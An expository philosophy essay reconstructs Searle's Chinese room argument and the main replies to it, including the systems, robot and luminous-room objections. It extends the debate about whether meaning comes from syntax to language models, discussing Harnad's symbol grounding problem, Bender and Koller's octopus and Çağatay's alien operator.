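# Versions of the Chinese room argument about consciousness, intelligence, meaning and other properties

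## What was the original argument, and what changes when another property replaces understanding?

The Chinese room is an argument in the philosophy of mind against the view that running the right computer program is enough to have a mind. John Searle (1932–2025), an American philosopher at Berkeley, introduced it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for handling Chinese characters. The rules are so good that people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers, but the person still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle reasoned that a computer running the same rules wouldn't understand it either.

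That conclusion is about understanding. Searle and others have since drawn similar conclusions about meaning, consciousness, intelligence, feeling and action, sometimes by changing little more than the noun. Whether the argument still holds after the change depends on what supported the original conclusion.

### The room

The paper targeted a particular program. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the one at issue as SAM (Script Applier Mechanism). If a story says that a man ordered a hamburger, that it arrived burned to a crisp, and that he stormed out without paying, people will say he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions eating. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held a "script", a stored outline of what people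 typically know about restaurants.

Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Applied to Schank's work, strong AI amounts to two claims, that the machine understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. Searle added in a note that Schank himself need not hold either claim. He also said that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's program and would apply to any computer simulation of a human mental phenomenon.

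Searle tested the theory by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says minds work. He imagined himself in the computer's place, locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing that he cannot tell from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. A second batch arrives with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first, purely by shape. A third batch follows, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the rules the program, and the symbols he returns answers. In time he gets so quick at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody reading his answers could tell them from a native speaker's.

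Below, "the operator" means whoever is in the room. The idea of a person running a program by hand is older than the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument*, the mathematician Alan Turing wrote a chess program in 1948 for what he called a paper machine, a set of instructions that a person could carry out without knowing chess.

Retellings often omit the second half of the story, in which the people outside also hand in stories and questions in English, and the operator answers them as any English speaker would. The two sets of answers look equally good from outside, but the operator knows what the English words mean and is only matching shapes in Chinese. The English case serves as the experiment's control. The same person in the same room produces answers of the same quality in both languages, and can say which case involves understanding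 and which doesn't.

Searle concluded from this that he had everything a program could give him and still understood nothing of the Chinese stories. He concluded that Schank's computer understood nothing of any story in any language, because it had nothing more than he did. He was more cautious on the claim about explanation. He did not claim to have shown that his understanding of English involves no symbol manipulation, only that nobody had given a reason to think it does.

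Some of Searle's critics objected that understanding comes in degrees and kinds. Searle agreed, but thought his argument needed only one clear case of not understanding at all. He understood English well, French less well, German even less well, and Chinese not at all.

### The replies he had already heard

Searle had tried the example out on workers in artificial intelligence before he published it, and the paper answers the objections he had collected.

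Defenders of the systems reply accept that the operator does not understand Chinese, but they hold that the whole system does, including the operator, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answered by imagining that the operator memorises everything and does all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle also thought the reply would attribute understanding too widely, since a stomach processes information at some level of description and nobody thinks it understands anything.

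The robot reply objects that the room is cut off from the world. If the computer were in a robot with a camera and limbs, and could move about and hammer nails, its symbols would connect with things. Searle answered that anyone who asks for such connections has already conceded that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he does not know that and only follows rules.

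In the brain simulator reply, the program reproduces each firing at the synapses of a Chinese speaker reading the story, instead of working with facts about restaurants. If we deny that this machine understands, the argument goes, we must also deny that the speaker does. Searle found this an odd proposal from supporters of strong AI, since they had promised to explain the mind without the details of the brain. His main answer was that the program copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states. He illustrated this by having the operator work a network of water pipes instead of shuffling symbols.

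Finally, according to the other minds reply, we know only from their behaviour that other people understand, so a computer that behaves equally well deserves the same credit. Searle answered that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He thought the room showed that what we attribute must be more than computation and its output.

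Searle answered two more replies. The first combined the simulated brain, the robot body and the appeal to the whole system. Searle agreed that we would credit such a robot with a mind, but only until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. The second was that future engineers might build devices with whatever causal powers minds require. Searle did not object to this, but said it was no longer strong AI.

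### Three steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses the core of the argument into a short refutation, which with small changes of wording runs:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. The operator could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Step one is only the claim that *some* program will do, so step two has to hold for every candidate, however sophisticated. This is why Searle insisted that the details of Schank's program did not matter. Step two is also about what *could* happen, since nobody has run such a program by hand. An imagined case can count against strong AI only if strong AI covers every possible system that runs the program, as it does if understanding consists in running the program.

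Stevan Harnad gives the clearest explanation of why one operator should settle the matter for all computers. He edited the journal that published Searle's paper, and though he thought it trivial at first, he ended up defending its central point. *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (Harnad, 2001) explains that Searle is attacking the view that mental states are computational states, and that computational states do not depend on the hardware. If that view is right, every system running a given program must share whatever mental states the program supplies, so if one system lacks them, they all do. Ordinarily nobody can look into another mind to check, but here a person can run the program and check from the inside. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope".

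One objection is that a person couldn't run the program. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, sets out a "bare bones" version of the argument very close to the three steps. He objects that an operator working on paper would be far too slow, and one working from memory would make too many mistakes. Harnad seems right to treat this as a practical difficulty rather than one of principle. Hauser concedes in a note that human limits are no objection if the room is a counterexample to the claim that computation by its nature suffices for thought.

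Hauser's complaint about the conclusion is better. He finds at least three claims under the label "strong AI": that computers can think or someday will, that some already do, and that thinking simply is computing of the right kind. The three steps bear only on the last claim. They leave open that a computer might think because of something other than its program. Searle said as much himself, since brains are machines and brains think, but Hauser argues that Searle's presentation tempts readers to conclude much more.

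The argument also has a gap between what it shows about the operator and what it concludes about programs. Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, writes the argument out in nine lines, six of which just describe the scene. The scene directly supports the claim that the operator lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker. A conclusion about what programs can do needs a further premise, which Shaffer thinks is false. He imagines a world in which, by a law of nature, meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of symbol-handling. In that world, the operator understands nothing only because the rules in the room are not rich enough.

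This counterexample is weaker than it looks. Searle lets the operator run any program, so the rules can be as rich as Shaffer likes. And if meaning appears only where an extra law of nature holds, the program is not enough by itself, which is what Searle set out to show. The counterexample could still help somewhat if a defender of strong AI claims only that programs suffice given the actual laws of nature. But the argument has a gap even without Shaffer's imagined world. In the three-step form, the gap is in the phrase "any system that runs it", because the argument works only if the operator is such a system.

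### Putting another property in its place

Searle's 1980 paper soon moved from understanding to other properties. Its abstract is about intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about Paris. In answering the robot reply, Searle said that the robot has no intentional states, and near the end he said that mistaking a simulation for the real thing is the same error whether the subject is cognition, pain or love. By 2010 he was saying that the room had shown that a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy correctly notes that the original argument does not directly support that restatement.

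To see what such a restatement needs, let F stand for whatever property a program supposedly cannot supply:

1. If strong AI is true of F, there is a program such that any system that runs it thereby comes to have F.
2. The operator could run that program without coming to have F.
3. So strong AI is false of F.

The form is as good as before. Everything now hangs on step two, and in the original people accepted step two because they imagined asking the operator, who would say that the Chinese still meant nothing. For that answer to establish the step, three things must be true:

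1. The operator lacks F at the start.
2. The operator would notice gaining F.
3. If the program produced F, the operator would be the one to have it.

Searle never lists these conditions. They are a reconstruction of what he assumes in his second step, although his critics, and Harnad, who sides with him, have debated parts of it.

Much of that dispute concerns whether the operator would notice understanding Chinese. Harnad says the argument depends on understanding being a conscious state, one whose presence or absence a person can detect and truthfully report. Hauser thinks the argument goes wrong here. Observers outside the room see every sign of understanding, while the operator finds none. He argues that treating the operator's report as decisive assumes what functionalists deny. (Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that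 role.) The operator might understand Chinese unconsciously.

Harnad replies that unconscious knowledge has its limits. Your fingers may dial a phone number that you cannot recall, but nobody would say you understood a language if you exchanged letters in it with a pen pal for a lifetime without being able to read any of them. Harnad has the stronger argument if "understanding" is meant in the ordinary sense, because an operator who cannot say whether the story was about a hamburger or a funeral has not understood it.

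Schank, however, used "understand" in a sense different from the ordinary one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained in 1978 that he meant his program could build a linked causal chain representing what took place in the story. An operator could build such a chain on scratch paper without knowing it. So even for the word "understands", whether the operator would notice depends on which sense is meant.

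Supporters of the systems reply say that the operator is a component, and that a component's failure to understand is no evidence about whether the whole system understands. Searle responded by imagining an operator who memorises the whole system, so that it becomes part of the person. This does not quite defeat the reply, because people have parts that do things they cannot do themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Jack Copeland's example of modules in the brain that solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls. Supporters of the virtual mind reply go further and suggest that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the operator and the whole system. If either suggestion is right, the operator's failure to understand Chinese does not count against the claim that running the program produces understanding. The title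 of Schank's 1978 paper attributes understanding to the computer, while the text attributes it to the program, so his wording does not settle which was supposed to understand.

The remaining requirement is that the operator start without F. "Understands Chinese" meets it because Searle knew no Chinese. Plain "understands" would fail, since the operator understands the English rules. The argument also works for other languages. To test a program that answers in English, we could put someone who reads only Chinese in the room and translate the rulebook into Chinese.

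The argument requires a property that the operator lacks before running the program, and neither consciousness nor intelligence meets this requirement. The operator is already conscious when the first symbol arrives, and following a long and complicated rulebook already takes intelligence. After a day's work, the operator will still have both properties and would give the same report whether or not the program contributed anything. Changing the operator does not help, because anyone who can follow the rules and then report honestly what it was like has both properties before starting.

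## Does the argument about meaning stand without the room?

Searle had a second argument, which reaches the same conclusion about strong AI from general claims about programs and minds. This argument has no operator, so if it works, it no longer matters that the operator in the room is conscious and intelligent from the start.

Searle (1984), in *Can Computers Think?*, laid it out in numbered premises, and he gave it again for a wider audience in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990). With small changes of wording, the later version runs:

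1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Syntax here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them by shape. In one of Searle's examples, a machine follows a rule to print a 0, move one square left and erase a 1. It can do this whatever the 0s and 1s stand for, even if they stand for nothing. Semantics means what symbols or thoughts are about. When Searle thinks about the last presidential election, words go through his mind, but they are about the election only because he attaches meanings to them.

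If running some program were enough for having a mind, then by the second premise it would also be enough for having semantic contents. By the first premise, a program supplies only syntax, so syntax would be enough for semantics. The third premise rules this out.

The argument about meaning applies not just to understanding Chinese but to any mental state that is about something, such as wishing for a cold beer or wondering whether interest rates will fall. It doesn't apply so easily to a pain or a mood, which may not be about anything. A version about consciousness or intelligence would have to replace semantics with that property in the second and third premises, and the new third premise would need a separate defense.

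### Is the third premise a logical truth?

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. In *Could a Machine Think?*, which appeared alongside Searle's article, Churchland and Churchland (1990) estimated that this premise carries 90 percent of the weight of Searle's conclusion, which is almost identical to it. They accused Searle of begging the question, because classical AI researchers assumed that the right processing of symbols, with suitable inputs and outputs, would produce understanding, and the third premise denies this.

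Searle answered that he hadn't argued much for the premise because he took it to be a logical truth. He had called it a conceptual truth in 1984, and he repeated the claim in his lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* If he is right, the room only illustrates the premise, and in 1984 he described it as a reminder of something we knew all along. But the 1990 article introduces the same premise as something the room had demonstrated. The difference matters because, if the premise depends on the room, every doubt about the operator is also a doubt about the premise.

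Searle's appeal to definitions doesn't show that manipulating symbols is insufficient for meaning. He is right that formal symbols with no meaning of their own differ from states with content, but two properties can differ even though one is sufficient for the other. Being divisible by four is not the same as being even, yet every number divisible by four is even. Searle's premise is also easy to accept in a weaker form than he needs, namely that not all symbol manipulation produces meaning. Bricks by themselves are not sufficient for a house, but some arrangements of bricks are houses. Similarly, defenders of strong AI claimed only that some very complicated kind of symbol manipulation would produce meaning.

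Not everyone accepts the premise. Searle once asked whether anyone was willing to deny it "straight out". Rapaport (2017) quotes the question and denies the premise, arguing that the right kind of purely syntactic processing is enough for a computer to understand a language.

Searle briefly gave a better argument, which does not rely on the operator's failure to understand. Suppose the operator reads the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone looking in through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. The shapes and rules are the same in all three readings, so they can't be what makes the symbols Chinese. The argument also fits how logicians work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they first define the symbols and rules of a formal system and have to supply an interpretation separately.

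The chess example shows that shapes and rules, considered in the abstract, don't determine a single meaning, but it is less convincing about a machine at work. If a symbol appears whenever a hamburger is in front of a robot's camera, and makes the robot's arm move towards the hamburger, then "hamburger" is a better interpretation of the symbol than a chess move. Searle would say that the camera and the arm are not syntax. But even without a camera, a machine running a program always involves causes and effects, so it isn't obvious that "syntax by itself" describes that machine either.

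### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland tried to show that a premise can seem as obvious as Searle's and still be false. They imagine a critic of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic replies that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it. To support the last claim, the critic has a man pump a magnet up and down in a dark room. On Maxwell's theory, the man is making electromagnetic waves and so should be making light, but the room stays pitch-black.

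The critic would have been wrong, because the magnet does send out waves of the same kind as light. It moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for human eyes to detect them. In the 1860s Maxwell could only have rejected the third premise and called for more research, and Churchland and Churchland recommend the same response to Searle. They agree that the room does not understand Chinese, and they doubt that rule-following programs will ever think, because classical AI has a poor record and the brain has a very different design. But they object that the room's apparent lack of meaning is weak evidence about what symbol processing can do, since nobody yet knows what meaning consists in.

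Searle replied that the comparison fails because the theory of light is entirely about physical causes. Symbols such as 0 and 1 are abstract and have no physical powers for researchers to discover. The hardware does have such powers. His own computers gave off heat and a humming noise, and he saw no logical reason why a computer couldn't give off consciousness too, although he thought the idea scientifically out of the question. But any such consciousness would come from the hardware, which doesn't matter according to strong AI.

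Searle is right that the comparison with light does not show that symbol processing produces meaning. Maxwell's theory won acceptance because electromagnetic waves turned out to behave just as light does, and nobody has found a similar match between symbol processing and meaning. But the luminous room only has to show that the third premise needs evidence, and it does so unless Searle's reply holds. His reply allows for only two possible sources of a mind: an abstract program that causes nothing, and the physics of some particular hardware.

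### What running a program adds

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, pointed out that a program lying on a shelf can't cause anything. It can't even add two and two, let alone think. People working in AI can accept this, because they are interested in programs running on machines, where each state causes the next.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers made this point with a parody of Searle's derivation. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false, and it doesn't follow because the premises are about a recipe as text, while the conclusion is about what happens when somebody bakes.

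Searle could answer that a cake is crumbly because of its flour and butter. A recipe specifies its ingredients, and following it with sand would not make a cake. A program, however, can run on any suitable material, including, in his example, old beer cans and windmills. So the parody shows that the form of Searle's argument is faulty, but not that a program can produce meaning in any material.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) gives a fuller account of what running a program involves. In the simplest case, a program is a set of rules of the form (state, input) → (new state, output). A physical system implements the program if we can match its physical states, inputs and outputs with those in the rules so that, for every rule, the matching state and input would reliably cause the matching new state and output. This must hold even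 for rules that are never used.

A turnstile is a small example. A coin unlocks it, and a push lets one person through and locks it again. Steel and plastic turnstiles can both work this way. The pattern of cause and effect is a physical fact about each turnstile, but it doesn't depend on the material. Any machine running the program must have that pattern. (Searle later argued that whether something runs a program depends on an observer, which Chalmers denies.) Searle came close to recognising such patterns when he wrote that symbols' only power is to cause the next step while the program is running.

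"Syntax" in the third premise could therefore mean two things. If it means the abstract program, the premise is hard to dispute, but it follows only that a program that isn't running doesn't think. If it means the causal pattern that all machines running the program share, the argument reaches the conclusion Searle wanted, but the premise becomes a claim about what causal patterns can and can't produce, which we can't settle by definition. The derivation seems compelling only if we read the word in the first sense in the premise and in the second sense in the conclusion.

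Some of Searle's opponents think that AI researchers never relied on syntax alone. Robert Damper's *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried* describes John Haugeland's view that a real program must be something a machine can carry out and someone can interpret. According to Haugeland, the only disagreement is about which causal powers a machine needs. Chalmers accepts that programs are syntactic and deliberately leaves meaning out of his definition of running one. He thinks that if a machine's states have meaning, their causes and effects will explain it.

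### What would make a symbol mean "hamburger"?

Philosophers have two main kinds of theory that explain meaning by causes. The word "hamburger", whose Chinese equivalent the operator does not know, can serve as an example.

According to one approach, a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states inside the system. A state means "hamburger" if it has the right connections with the system's states for beef, buns, restaurants and eating. These connections must affect what the system infers. For example, they might lead it from "he ordered a hamburger" to "he was expecting food", or from "it was burned" to "he may not want to pay". Philosophers call one version of this approach conceptual role semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Schank's programs in the same family, together with William Rapaport's "syntactic semantics", in which the system links words to concepts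 that are also pieces of syntax.

If this approach is right, Searle's third premise may be false, since a program can fix all the relations among a system's states. But different things can have the same relations. Suppose a restaurant program treats hamburgers and omelettes alike, as hot dishes that customers order, eat, and send back if burned. Then nothing in the program makes one symbol mean hamburgers and the other omelettes. Linking the first symbol to a "beef" symbol helps only if the "beef" symbol already means beef, and the same question arises about it. A larger network, like one a system might learn from a great deal of text, would leave fewer interpretations that fit, but nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

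The other approach explains meaning through links with the world. A state means "hamburger" if the system uses it to represent the presence of hamburgers and the state has the right causal connection with them. Schank's program fails this test, because no hamburger has ever affected it. A robot with a camera might pass. Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan all developed theories of this kind.

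In 1984 Searle restated his answer to the robot reply, using a hamburger as the example. The robot picks up a hamburger, and the operator inside receives the symbol for hamburger as a result, but still has no idea what the symbol means. Searle concluded that causal links are irrelevant unless some mind represents them.

This conclusion assumes that whatever handles a symbol has to know about the link that gives the symbol its meaning. But causal theorists hold that the link only has to exist and the system needn't know about it, just as people talked about water long before anyone knew what it was or how words come to refer to it. Fodor replied to Searle in 1980 that a man sitting in a robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, but that this doesn't show that every link would be wrong. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

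It is hard to say what a symbol means partly because thoughts can be mistaken. If a plastic hamburger also sets off the robot's symbol, why does the symbol mean "hamburger" and not "hamburger or plastic hamburger"? Dretske and Millikan looked for the answer in a state's history. For Dretske, a state has genuine content only if natural selection or learning gave it its role. If the robot learned to use the symbol because it led to real hamburgers, then applying it to a plastic one is a mistake. If engineers had simply installed the symbol, the robot would not have a real belief, however well it behaved. Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his theory seems to allow that an artificial system could have real beliefs if it acquired its states by learning.

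Anyone who adopts the second approach has to accept something close to Searle's third premise. Two robots could run the same program, one in a kitchen where hamburgers set off a certain symbol and one in a bakery where doughnuts do. If links with the world fix meaning, the symbol means different things in the two robots, so the program alone doesn't determine the symbol's meaning. Fodor conceded to Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough to have that brain's beliefs. Yet on this theory both robots could have states with meaning, even though their brains are computers.

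### Is a machine's meaning only borrowed?

Searle did not think either approach explained the kind of meaning that thoughts have. He distinguished original intentionality, which a state has in itself, from derived intentionality, which it has only because someone interprets it. The word "hamburger" on a menu is about hamburgers because people read it that way, while a customer's craving for one is about hamburgers whether or not anybody interprets it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle used this distinction against critics who observed that the symbols in the room are Chinese writing and so already have meanings. He replied that they have those meanings only for the Chinese speakers outside. In his view, the same is true of everything that goes on in a computer.

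This is a good answer to the critics who pointed to the writing. It is much weaker against causal theories, because a causal link doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Alan Turing, which is still of Turing even if viewers mistake him for someone else. Similarly, an onlooker might wrongly take the robot's hamburger symbol to stand for a sandwich.

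Searle could fairly object that a photograph of Turing doesn't think about him. Tree rings also carry information about a tree's age without thinking about it. So thoughts must have something that photographs and tree rings lack. Dretske would say this is the right history. For Searle it seems to be consciousness, since he held that a state with original intentionality must at least be capable of becoming conscious. Dennett accuses Searle of confusing meaning with awareness of meaning. Searle at least needs a separate argument for the link between meaning and consciousness, because the distinction between syntax and semantics doesn't supply one.

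Dennett rejects the distinction between the two kinds of intentionality. He holds that people, like machines, have only derived intentionality, and that running the right program on a fast enough machine is sufficient for it. On his view, when we say that a robot wants a hamburger and believes there is one in the fridge, we are using a method for predicting that it will go to the fridge, and we use the same method when we say this about a friend. Dennett therefore denies all three of Searle's premises. He finds the first doubtful because, unless we fix some details of the machine, a program is only a pattern of marks "as inert as wallpaper". He thinks the second is false if it means that minds have the intrinsic kind of content Searle had in mind, and that the third is false of running programs.

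This is a lot to give up to answer Searle. If a state has meaning only because someone interprets it, then the interpreter's own thoughts need an interpreter too, and it is hard to see where this would end. Searle made a similar point in 1980, when he said that meanings that depend on observers always rest on the observers' original intentionality. A reply to Searle also doesn't need to go as far as Dennett's. Fodor accepted the distinction between original and derived intentionality, but spent years trying to explain how causal links with the world could give a brain state its content. If such an explanation succeeds for brains, Searle would need a reason why it couldn't also work for a machine with the same kinds of links.

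### From programs to computers

One can therefore accept the conclusion of Searle's derivation and still believe that a computer could think about hamburgers. Hauser thinks the ambiguous label "strong AI" helps Searle slide from the claim that thought is not just computation to the claim that computers don't think.

Searle denied drawing the second conclusion. In the 1990 article he wrote that he had not tried to prove that "a computer cannot think", and that whether people could build thinking systems out of other materials was "up for grabs". But other remarks of his give Hauser some support. In 1984 Searle had written that a computer is "by definition" unable to duplicate thoughts and feelings, however well it simulates them, and he ended even the 1990 article by saying that, where thinking is concerned, the computer "doesn't even get started". The derivation supports these remarks about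 computers only if a computer has nothing relevant to thought except its program.

Hauser finds a second ambiguity in what Searle wrote about the brain. Both versions of the derivation also have the premise that brains cause minds. Searle inferred from this that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of a brain. He compared this to saying that a diesel engine must be at least as powerful as a petrol engine to drive a car at the same speed. Taken that way, the claim is trivial, because it means only that whatever causes minds must be able to cause minds. But readers can easily take it to mean that a thinking machine would have to share the brain's biology, which doesn't follow.

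Churchland and Churchland remark that an artificial mind surely needn't have every power of the brain, such as the power to smell bad when it rots. They expect research to settle which of the brain's powers matter for thought. They mention the artificial retina and cochlea built by Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology, chips that respond to real light and sound much as the organs do, without any of the chemicals that nerve cells use. Searle allowed that Martians with only green slime in their heads could have minds if the slime had the right causal powers. He gave no independent test for those powers, so we cannot determine from his derivation whether a robot that had learned about hamburgers by handling them would have those powers.

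## Can a system that learns only from text mean what it says?

A robot could learn about hamburgers by handling them. A language model, a program that learns to predict text from a large store of writing, may have only sentences about them to learn from. Some critics of AI think sentences alone are not enough for meaning. Unlike Searle's argument, which is about programs as such, theirs is about what a system learns from. It also leads to predictions about what the system will be unable to do.

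### The dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more characters, so you never find out what any of them stands for.

Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a second language from Chinese text alone would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless. Scholars have managed something similar with ancient languages because they already had a language and knew a good deal about the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would have neither advantage, and Harnad thought that task impossible, even with the whole of Chinese literature to read. He compared a purely symbolic model of the mind to this first-language learner. He used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols could get their meaning from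 anything but more meaningless symbols.

Harnad proposed solving this with a neural network, a system that learns patterns by adjusting the connections between many simple units. The network could learn to pick out horses and stripes from sensory input. Defining "zebra" as a horse with stripes would then allow someone who had never seen a zebra to recognise one. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes the more general point that the circle of definitions ends once enough of the defining words get their meaning from some other source.

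Harnad's problem is narrower than Searle's. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Harnad was criticizing only symbolic AI and hoped his problem could be solved, while Searle's objection also covers neural networks. Language models are neural networks, but Harnad wanted networks to connect words with sensory input. A network that receives only text can't do that, so it seems able to relate words only to other words, as a dictionary does.

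### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a network that learns only from text has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent a speaker uses it to convey. Understanding *e* means working out *i*, but text supplies only *e*.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict B's answers and notices that some words appear in similar contexts. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

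Small talk goes well, because it only has to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a catapult that throws coconuts and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of a couple of sticks she has. The octopus can't help, and A would discover the deception if the bear didn't eat her.

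Searle's operator receives finished rules from programmers, while the octopus has to find its own in the messages. The octopus is clever and gets lonely, so it has a mind, and its trouble can't be that it is only a program. A person who had nothing but the messages would be no better off. Better data might therefore solve the problem, and Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from, for example, text paired with photographs. Searle rejected a similar remedy when he answered the robot reply.

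The biggest difference between the two arguments is that the octopus fails when an islander asks for help fending off a bear, whereas Searle assumed that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. Bender and Koller deny that a system could get that far by learning from text alone, and predict that a sensitive enough test would expose it. Critics can therefore argue that the octopus does grasp meanings, or show that systems like it pass the test.

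### Meaning from other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. We understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" without any object to point to. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on what stamps look like. A stamp could be a chip inside the envelope, or a scent if ants ran the post office. It would count as a stamp roughly because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.

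Piantadosi and Hill hold a version of the view that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. They argue that text contains evidence of those relations because the people who wrote it had the concepts. On their view, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like. They say researchers must study how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out how much meaning it has, because they can't learn this from its training data.

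Bender and Koller had already answered a similar objection. They accepted that a system could learn relations among expressions from text, but denied that these amount to meaning, because they leave out what people use language for. Their definition also covers "justice" better than Piantadosi and Hill suggest, since it allows intents to be about bank accounts or purely imaginary worlds. The stamp is a better example, because it shows that the octopus could learn much of what we know when we understand a word. It doesn't show that this is enough for understanding, because the same relations among words might fit more than one set of things, as with the hamburgers and omelettes that a restaurant program treats alike.

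How serious this is depends on how much of the world's structure survives in text. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which we can think of as a position on a map with many dimensions. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 experiment by Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained on text recovered important features of how colours are arranged in colour space. They also cite Patel and Pavlick, who found that models could line up their own arrangement with the real one after only a few examples of what words refer to. Researchers have also matched the word maps of different languages and translated between them without a dictionary.

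Text might be able to fix reference too. If the map of colour words has the same shape as the map of colours, and the two fit together in only one way, then the shape alone determines which word goes with which colour. A very symmetrical shape would not be enough, because it would fit in several ways, like a blank square tile. But the more words the map includes, the less likely it is to be that symmetrical.

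This greatly weakens the objection that many different worlds would fit the same text. It doesn't completely answer Bender and Koller, because the researchers had both maps to match, the colours and the words, while a model that has only read text has just the words. The experiments show that such a model would need very little help to connect its words with colours, but they don't show that it has already done so. Whether it needs the connection depends on whether meaning requires a link to the world.

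Bender and Koller called the similarities that networks learn a "weak reflection" of meaning. They had more trouble with translation, admitting that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if models that learned each language separately came to translate as well as models that learned from paired texts. They could instead say that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But then a system could do a demanding task with language without grasping its meaning, and they would need to explain why answering A's message about the bear is different.

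According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the researchers in the field who answered a 2022 survey thought a model could gain some real understanding of language from text alone. The paper also describes Ellie Pavlick's view that studying models' internal representations should settle the question, and that thought experiments alone can't.

### An operator who looks for patterns

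Readers bring their own knowledge to thought experiments of this kind, which weakens the experiments. In a later example by Bender, quoted in the blog Observational Epidemiology (2025), you are in the National Library of Thailand, unable to read or speak Thai, with no illustrated books. The example makes the difficulty vivid, but you would be in the position of Harnad's second-language learner. You already know that books have page numbers and that stories have people in them, so you might eventually work out what some of the text means.

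Çağatay (2019), in *A Fair Version of the Chinese Room*, tried to remove this advantage. If we gave Searle's operator pictures of apples along with the Chinese word for "apple", the operator would soon learn the word, but only by drawing on an existing idea of apples. Çağatay calls this version unfair because a computer would have no such idea to draw on. The original room is unfair to the operator, who gets no pictures even though a computer could have a camera.

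In the fair version, the operator is an alien who has spent her life in a windowless starship with different laws of physics and has never seen a planet. She works in an "English room", where she follows rules in her own language to answer questions about the Solar System. Simple pictures come with some of the words, but she doesn't know what the pictures show.

Over months of this work, she notices that "Venus", "Earth" and "Saturn" go with "is a planet", while "the Moon" goes with "is a satellite of the Earth". She learns that every satellite orbits a planet. After reading that Mars is smaller than the Sun but bigger than a meteor, she can work out that the Sun is bigger than the meteor. She also sees that the bigger thing always comes with the bigger circle. Çağatay concludes that she has begun to understand English, and that Searle overlooked the role of pattern recognition in understanding.

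Çağatay understates the importance of the circles by describing the pictures as helpful but not necessary. Without them, the alien could work out that "bigger than" puts things in an order, but so do "older than" and "heavier than". More sentences would help her tell these relations apart, but she would still need to connect one of them with size. The circles let her do this because she has seen things of different sizes all her life. Her progress therefore fits rather well with Harnad's view that a little contact with the world makes a large amount of text much more informative.

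The example doesn't refute Searle either, though Çağatay thinks it is enough to show that some aliens would come to understand. Searle's argument only requires that an operator *could* run the program without understanding, and Çağatay accepts that a less observant alien might follow the rules and learn nothing. Çağatay also concedes that the alien uses consciousness and other abilities that a computer might not have.

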